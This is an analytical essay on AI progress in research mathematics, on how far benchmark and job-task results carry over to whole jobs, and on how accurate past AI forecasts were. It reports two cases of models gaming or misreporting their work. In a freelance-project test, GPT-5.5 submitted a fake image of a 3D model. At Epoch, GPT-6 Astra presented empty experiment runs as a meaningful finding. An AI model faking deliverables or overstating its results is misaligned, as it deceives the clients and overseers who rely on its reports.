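|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems | Geometry only |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 olympiad problems, silver-medal level | People translated the problems, and some took days |
| July 2025 | General models from OpenAI and Google | 5 of 6 olympiad problems, gold-medal level | Contest problems |
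| July 2025 | Best model at the launch of FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | Answers only, no proofs |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Answers only, no proofs |
| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems | People chose the problems |
| November 2026 | Claude, guided by Levent Alpöge | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Months of expert guidance |

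Tier 4 contains the hardest, research-level problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated after GPT-6 Astra's score.

### A program for geometry only

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reported that the program did about as well as human gold medalists on its 30 test problems. But the test included only problems that the program's formal language could express. AlphaGeometry solved 54 percent of all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

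The program has two parts, which *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as working in a loop. A *symbolic engine* applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has listed everything that follows from a figure. It cannot add points to the figure, which many proofs require, so a language model suggests them. A simple example is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

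1. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests a new point D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine finds that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine is still stuck, the language model suggests another point.

Few olympiad proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so the developers generated their own. A program drew random figures, and the engine derived facts about them and traced each fact back to the steps it depended on. Whenever a proof used a point that did not appear in the fact being proved, it gave the language model an example of a helpful extra point to learn from.

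This design was hard to extend to more problems. *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that new vocabulary, for concepts such as moving points, raised the share of olympiad geometry problems the language could express from 66 to 88 percent. Most of the rest involved inequalities, three dimensions or an unlimited number of points. People had to write new terms and rules for every extension. The basic approach doesn't work outside geometry. The engine can list nearly every useful fact about one figure, but in number theory the list of consequences never ends, and the missing idea is rarely as simple as adding a point.

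### Training on answers a computer can check

DeepMind's AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language that can express nearly any kind of mathematics. A program called a *proof checker* validates a Lean proof by testing whether every step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of that year's six olympiad problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve the hardest. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

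AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning on 80 million statements that another AI had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia (2025). It tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean's checker determined the reward, so a persuasive but wrong argument got no reward. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practice on a statement that differed from the original problem.

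In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced gold-medal scores from general language models, which read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said the company's model worked under the students' time limits, without internet or other tools. Wei stressed that OpenAI had not used a narrow method made for the task.

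Companies train such models partly on problems with known answers. In one common method, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each solution more or less likely according to

reward − average reward of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems it can sometimes solve. The method works for anything with checkable answers, including programming, and nobody has to write rules for each subject. However, it also rewards bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, which a proof checker would catch.

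AI went from AlphaGeometry to a gold medal in the whole olympiad in 18 months, but the method changed. Someone extrapolating from AlphaGeometry alone would have expected a larger set of geometry rules. AlphaProof was more similar to the general models, since both learned by trying problems and having a computer check the results.

### From contests to open problems

In 2026 a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem (Scientific American, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). In July Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about polynomials. Mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

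OpenAI's release on October 6 was much broader, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

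The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. AI proved two weaker results first. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6 percent. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

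After the August result, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week before. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof about three months later. Maynard may well have been right about those approaches, since the proof appears to rely on quite different mathematics. The August result was weak evidence that its own method would lead to a proof, but strong evidence that AI could do original work in number theory, and anyone forecasting a proof needed to consider both.

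### What a checked proof guarantees

Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no version written for people to read. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that incorrect proofs of the hypothesis appear every year. Reading Alpöge's line by line could have taken years, but Lean's users certified it as correct in a day.

They followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The first can be surprisingly hard to answer. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. His version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural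 numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

The Riemann proof passed all four tests, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Lean's standard library, where experts had vetted it, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Agreement among several checkers matters because researchers had used AI to find bugs in Lean and other checkers earlier in 2026, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

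A Lean check does not verify the written argument that comes with the code, so a theorem can be true even if the explanation people read is wrong. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match its written one.

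### What people predicted

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, compared forecasts in late 2021. Christiano published the exchange in early 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. Scored at exactly 8 and 16 percent, their forecasts have Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.71. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought the result unlikely, as did participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

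Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and that apparently did not happen. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students managed. But under the rule Christiano had set beforehand, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025 both gold-medal models failed on problem 6. A forecaster who treated winning gold and solving the hardest problem as the same milestone would have been wrong about one of them.

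Many mathematicians thought contest results were weak evidence of research ability. A contest problem has a known, short solution that uses school mathematics, while an open problem may take years to solve or be beyond every existing method. A blog post on AlphaGeometry, with the same title as DeepMind's 2024 paper *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, stated that AI by itself "cannot prove any useful theorems". Buzzard said in 2025 that when he arrived at university with an olympiad gold medal, he could not have helped the researchers there. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, saw some of FrontierMath's hardest questions in 2024 and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Twenty-two months later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of an even harder set.

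The skeptics were right that contest skill is not research skill, so a gold medal is still not proof of research ability. But that difference was not a basis for predicting how long AI would take to get from one to the other, and general models did it in about 15 months.

By October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts were writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Alex Kontorovich said of the result on zeta zeros, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honors in mathematics (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

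### What the proofs leave out

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and build theories that others can use. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that a certified answer is not yet a solution, because mathematicians want a proof they can understand and build on. If the full domain means proving open theorems, AI has reached it, at least for many problems, but whether AI can do everything mathematicians do is still an open question.

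The Riemann proof shows how far a proof can be from an explanation. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced the same day. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A much shorter Lean proof appeared on November 25, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of AI. The guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The Lean proof may contain new concepts, but we can't tell how much theory Claude built until people have worked through the code.

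There is less evidence about whether AI can choose research questions. OpenAI gave its model a list of known problems, and Alpöge directed Claude toward a famous one for months. In August, though, Claude had failed at the Riemann hypothesis and found a related result instead. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told TechSpot that this was evidence of "interesting mathematical research", rather than of solving only the problems people give it. Switching to a related question is a small part of choosing what to study. A better test would be whether mathematicians start working on questions that AI has posed, but nobody seems to have set a standard for measuring this.

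Solving a problem can remove a reason to develop theory. In September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use in engineering, so much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while working on it.

### The subject or the general pace of AI?

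Mathematics suits AI because a checker can throw away failures. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has about a 95 percent chance of proving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. A self-driving taxi or home robot, by contrast, has to succeed almost every time. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it tried, but the release still changed the field.

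But mathematics was just as easy to check in 2014, and proof checkers have existed since the 1960s, so ease of checking cannot explain why progress came when it did. The timing seems to be due mainly to general language models, which companies were paying to improve for many other purposes. DeepMind's work on AlphaGeometry made a wider range of geometry problems solvable, while the general models progressed to research mathematics.

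The general pace of AI progress alone cannot explain the result either. In March 2026, eight months after the olympiad golds, every language model in the GTO Wizard test still lost at poker, and home robots in September finished little more than half their chores. Improvements in general models probably determined when AI began to advance quickly in mathematics, and being able to check answers exactly and with little effort helped it get further there than in other subjects. In early 2024, a forecaster who studied only AlphaGeometry could have correctly predicted that it would not get far beyond geometry and still have been wrong about mathematics, because the system that led to the later progress was being built for another purpose.

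## Do high scores on coding and office tasks carry over to whole jobs?

A computer can rarely check a day's office work the way it can check a proof. Researchers measure work skills mainly with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. These are also restricted demonstrations, because somebody has described each task in full, supplied the files, and usually picked something a program can grade. An employee often has to work out what the boss wants, wait for colleagues, and meet unwritten standards.

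### How METR measures a time horizon

METR converts benchmark results into human working time. It calculates an agent's *time horizon* in four steps:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and average the times of the successful attempts.
2. Run the AI agent on every task six times.
3. Fit a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

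The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 percent time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. For an invented agent with H = 2 hours and k = 1, the formula gives:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

To succeed 99 percent of the time, this agent would need tasks that take a person little more than a minute.

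GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

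METR's human times come from contractors who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code well might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Faster growth, uncertain levels

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had been running out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January test set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

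The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from roughly 12 to 62 hours. METR (2026) had estimated in March that correcting for noisy human times might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

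A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends METR's line assumes that the next tenfold increase will take about as much progress as the last one.

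### What happens when a program can't grade the work?

METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score. Models were improving on these too, but from a much lower level. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

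Companies can train models automatically on tasks where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, and this probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Even in programming, automatic tests cover only part of what makes work acceptable. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. A later comparison used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real open-source software problems. Project maintainers rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's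 conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

If that rate applied generally, an agent that passed 80 percent of its tests would produce acceptable code only 40 percent of the time. This estimate may be too harsh on the agents, because maintainers also reject code from people, and a human programmer can normally fix the problems and resubmit. But a benchmark score based only on tests clearly overstates how much of the work is finished.

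### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

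| Date | System | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three results appear in *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The last appears in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The next-best systems in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent.

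The test setup contributed to the result, along with better models. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, three times as much as the other models. The result is still real, since an employer could use the same arrangement, but the score reflects the whole system and its budget.

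The judges have to be people, at least for now. The Center for AI Safety tried automatic judges, which overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. To do that, an AI judge has to use the same professional software that gives AI workers trouble.

新智元 also reports that human working time was a poor predictor of how hard a project was for AI. METR's scale depends on human working time predicting difficulty for AI, which it does fairly well in software. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore little help in predicting whether a model can do a six-hour animation job.

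Even a score of 100 percent would not mean that AI could do every freelancer's job. Each project came with written instructions and the necessary files, so the test left out finding the client and agreeing on what the client wanted.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tests models on work its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the models by the same standard as the employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They consider such a result a failed task, because someone still has to find and fix every mistake.

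Some of the mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed the problem.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a forecaster with only their benchmark scores would not have expected the 17-point gap. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which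 would make it hard for them to check their own work.

But the finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had earlier removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, models could fail every remaining task for years while taking over more of the work. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analyzing a data center.

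### Which research tasks can OpenAI delegate?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (published November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks its own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

The average hides large differences between types of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when something known to matter goes wrong. The code that runs a model has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so an agent needs to know much more about its surroundings to write it.

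These figures come from real requests, so they are more relevant than a benchmark but harder to compare over time. Researchers decide what to delegate and probably give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post of the same name from September, confirms that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. The true improvement since March may therefore be larger than a doubling.

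The September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's definition covers only the part of a junior researcher's job that a supervisor can specify, though the word "intern" might suggest the whole job.

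### Right once or right every time

Someone who does a job has to get the easy parts right every day. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the set starting from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants.

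Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors about text. An employer could avoid some of the visual mistakes by not giving the model work that depends on reading images.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but obscure its worst. Best performance matters more for a research mathematician, while worst performance matters more for someone who processes invoices. A single benchmark score can therefore greatly understate how useful a model is in one job and overstate it in another. High reliability also takes many trials to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, even 100 invoices without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 3 percent.

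### More code, but not many more products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so by that measure the extra code was not obviously worse.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

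Simple arithmetic can account for a gap of this size. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, AI multiplies the speed of that part by a, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/a)

A rise of 180 percent means a = 2.8, so 30 percent more releases implies that s is about 0.36. We would expect this result if coding had been a little over a third of the work and AI had not sped up the rest. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 percent. This calculation is simplified, since 180 percent is the top of a range and developers may also put more into each release. But no improvement in coding scores could raise releases past that limit unless AI also sped up other work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build.

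### A lasting gap or a delay?

Some people expect the gap between tests and jobs to last, because benchmarks leave out what makes jobs hard. Others see a delay, in which performance at work follows test scores upward some months later. The two views make different predictions about the ratio between the task lengths AI can handle on benchmarks and at work. If the ratio stays the same, the gap is a fixed delay. With benchmark horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a ratio of r is a delay of

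3.6 × log₂(r) months

If the ratio keeps growing, work is falling further behind.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated this ratio from OpenAI's data. At 80 percent success, the task length estimated from benchmarks for a comparable model was 33 times the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle in the company's own work, a delay of about 18 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, so the delay was getting longer. Similar data from Google gave a ratio of 41.

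This is the most direct evidence for a lasting gap, but it depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold. Naam's figures give OpenAI's agents an 80 percent horizon of only about 12 minutes. On the curve from the worked example, an agent with that horizon would complete about 21 percent of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks of about that length. Agents apparently fail at short requests for reasons that have little to do with length, such as missing information. Some requests may be impossible, an objection Naam's post also discusses. If 10 percent of the requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam also had to estimate the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index, because METR had not measured every model.

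Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that gains on whole jobs are delayed rather than blocked by a lasting obstacle. The index's projects were far beyond AI when it was introduced, but the best score has since doubled about every 3.2 months on average, at least as fast as METR's horizons. The score is already at 41 percent, so it can't keep doubling, but a lasting obstacle in these projects should have slowed the rise by now. OpenAI's increase from 23 to 46 percent in seven months also suggests a delay, as does Epoch's partial automation of a chart task.

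The delay view therefore seems right for work that one person can describe and hand to another, though the delay varies greatly by type of work. There is much less reason to apply it to deciding what is worth doing, or to the output of whole companies. METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed useful, and nobody has yet published a series of such results showing how fast models are improving. Software releases have risen far less than coding activity, and higher coding scores alone can't close that gap. Both situations could change quickly if models learn to judge their own work better, which Epoch's November results suggest they still do badly.

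## How accurate were the forecasts made around these demonstrations?

Most of the forecasts described so far came from individuals, such as Irpan on StarCraft and Brown on poker, and people tend to remember only the best and worst. Forecasting websites and surveys are a fairer test because they record everyone's answers before anyone knows the outcome.

### Three questions on Metaculus

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus submit probabilities or dates, which the site combines into a community prediction. Three of its questions were about games covered earlier:

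| Question | Forecasters | Community prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI beat a ranked professional at Go in 2016? | 131 | 90% | Yes |
| When will an AI score an "impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional? | 258 | August 2019 | January 2019 |
| Will OpenAI Five win most of its games at The International 2018? | 48 | 89% | No |

The Go question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) opened on December 22, 2015, and closed on March 1, about a week before the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo had already beaten the professional Fan Hui 5–0 in October, but DeepMind kept the result secret until January. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) reports that the community prediction was 30 percent before the news and 90 percent afterward. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.01, where lower is better. The 90 percent forecast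 required little foresight, because AlphaGo's win over a professional was already public.

Users were less certain about the Lee Sedol match, giving AlphaGo about a 64 percent chance of winning just before it began. After two games, 73 of them answered the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* and together gave him a 25 percent chance. He won the fourth game.

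The StarCraft forecast was about six months too late. But on the Metaculus question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, the community had given a 25% chance of this happening before January 29, 2019, so the announcement on January 24 was not a great surprise. DeepMind had again kept its wins secret, this time for about five weeks.

That question resolved on a win restricted to one race on one map. *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) set a harder test in November 2019, a few weeks after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level. No AI had met that test when the question closed four years later. The restricted win therefore came earlier than forecast, but almost five years after it, AI had still not succeeded in the full domain.

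The third question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, names a system that OpenAI presented in June 2018, so everyone who answered could have known about its first wins against human teams. Later forecasters could also have known about its August 5 win over players who were, by OpenAI's account, in the 99.95th percentile. But 500 in every million players are better than that, and the professionals at The International were among the very best. The forecast of 89 percent has a Brier score of 0.79.

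Two questions are too few to show whether the community was overconfident. A forecaster whose 90 percent predictions come true 90 percent of the time would still get at least one of two such predictions wrong about a fifth of the time. Metaculus reviewed a larger sample of its own AI forecasts in 2023 and defended a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions against a critic who had called the results "near chance". That score is only a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent.

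### What did experts expect in 2016?

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2016, a few months after the Lee Sedol match. They contacted researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them, about a fifth, responded. DeepMind had not yet announced its StarCraft project, and no program had beaten professionals at no-limit poker.

The survey asked when each of 32 milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. One version asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. These are some of the median answers, with the verdicts that Levermore (2023) gave when he scored the forecasts:

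| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 year | 3 years | 5.5 years | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2 | 7 | 15 | No |
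| Write simple algorithms in Python | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

Levermore scored all 32 milestones as follows:

1. Choose a date 5.5 years after the survey. He was writing a year later than that, which left labs a year to build whatever had become feasible.
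2. Use the highest of the three probabilities whose date had arrived, or 10 percent if none had.
3. Judge whether any AI had publicly achieved the milestone.
4. Average the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes.

The result was a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore judged that 10 milestones had happened, while the forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated what the experts would have scored if they had expected everything later or sooner:

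| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times as far away | About 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| The experts' actual dates | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.25 |

The experts therefore had the overall pace about right. They were less successful at saying which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone a 30 percent chance would have scored

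(10/32) × 0.7² + (22/32) × 0.3² ≈ 0.215

which is practically the same as the experts' score. Nobody could have been sure in 2016 that 30 percent was the right figure, but the experts' own forecasts implied an average close to it. Levermore's rounding hides some of what they knew, because it treats a milestone that they thought 40 percent likely the same as one they thought 10 percent likely.

The answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. Respondents who were asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-40 song gave a median of ten years. Others were asked how likely this was to happen within ten years, and they said 27.5 percent. Levermore used only the answers to the first kind of question.

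### Would other judges have given the same score?

Levermore first calculated a score of 0.19. After readers objected, he changed StarCraft II to "not achieved" and a milestone about explaining moves in a game to "achieved". Only the second change affected the score, because the experts had given StarCraft a 50 percent chance, and a 50 percent forecast contributes 0.25 to the average whether or not the event happens. A 10 percent forecast contributes 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so reversing the verdict on one such forecast changes the overall score by 0.8/32 = 0.025.

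Readers questioned several other verdicts. Some thought ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already write a good school essay, or translate as well as an ordinary bilingual person. Others doubted that AI could transcribe noisy speech as well as people, or that language models had written Python under the survey's conditions.

The poker verdict is also open to question. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey with help from three judges, who agreed that Pluribus had met the World Series of Poker milestone. But Pluribus had won money at a six-player table, not won a tournament. The judges therefore accepted a restricted win as meeting the milestone that experts had been most confident about.

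Applying Levermore's method to different verdicts gives these scores:

| Verdicts changed | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Transcription and Python not achieved | 0.16 |
| None | 0.21 |
| School essay achieved | 0.24 |
| School essay and translation achieved | 0.26 |
| School essay and translation achieved, poker not achieved | 0.29 |

Each of these sets of verdicts is defensible, and depending on which one is used, the experts' forecasts score anywhere from clearly better to clearly worse than always saying 50 percent. The experts probably did somewhat better than chance, but 32 milestones with this many doubtful verdicts can't establish that.

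### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. One milestone in the 2016 survey was for AI to play new levels better than the best human players, which was also the goal of an existing AI competition. Experts gave it a 90 percent chance of being feasible by mid-2022. Alexander found this was the only milestone in the survey that fell outside the experts' 10 to 90 percent range.

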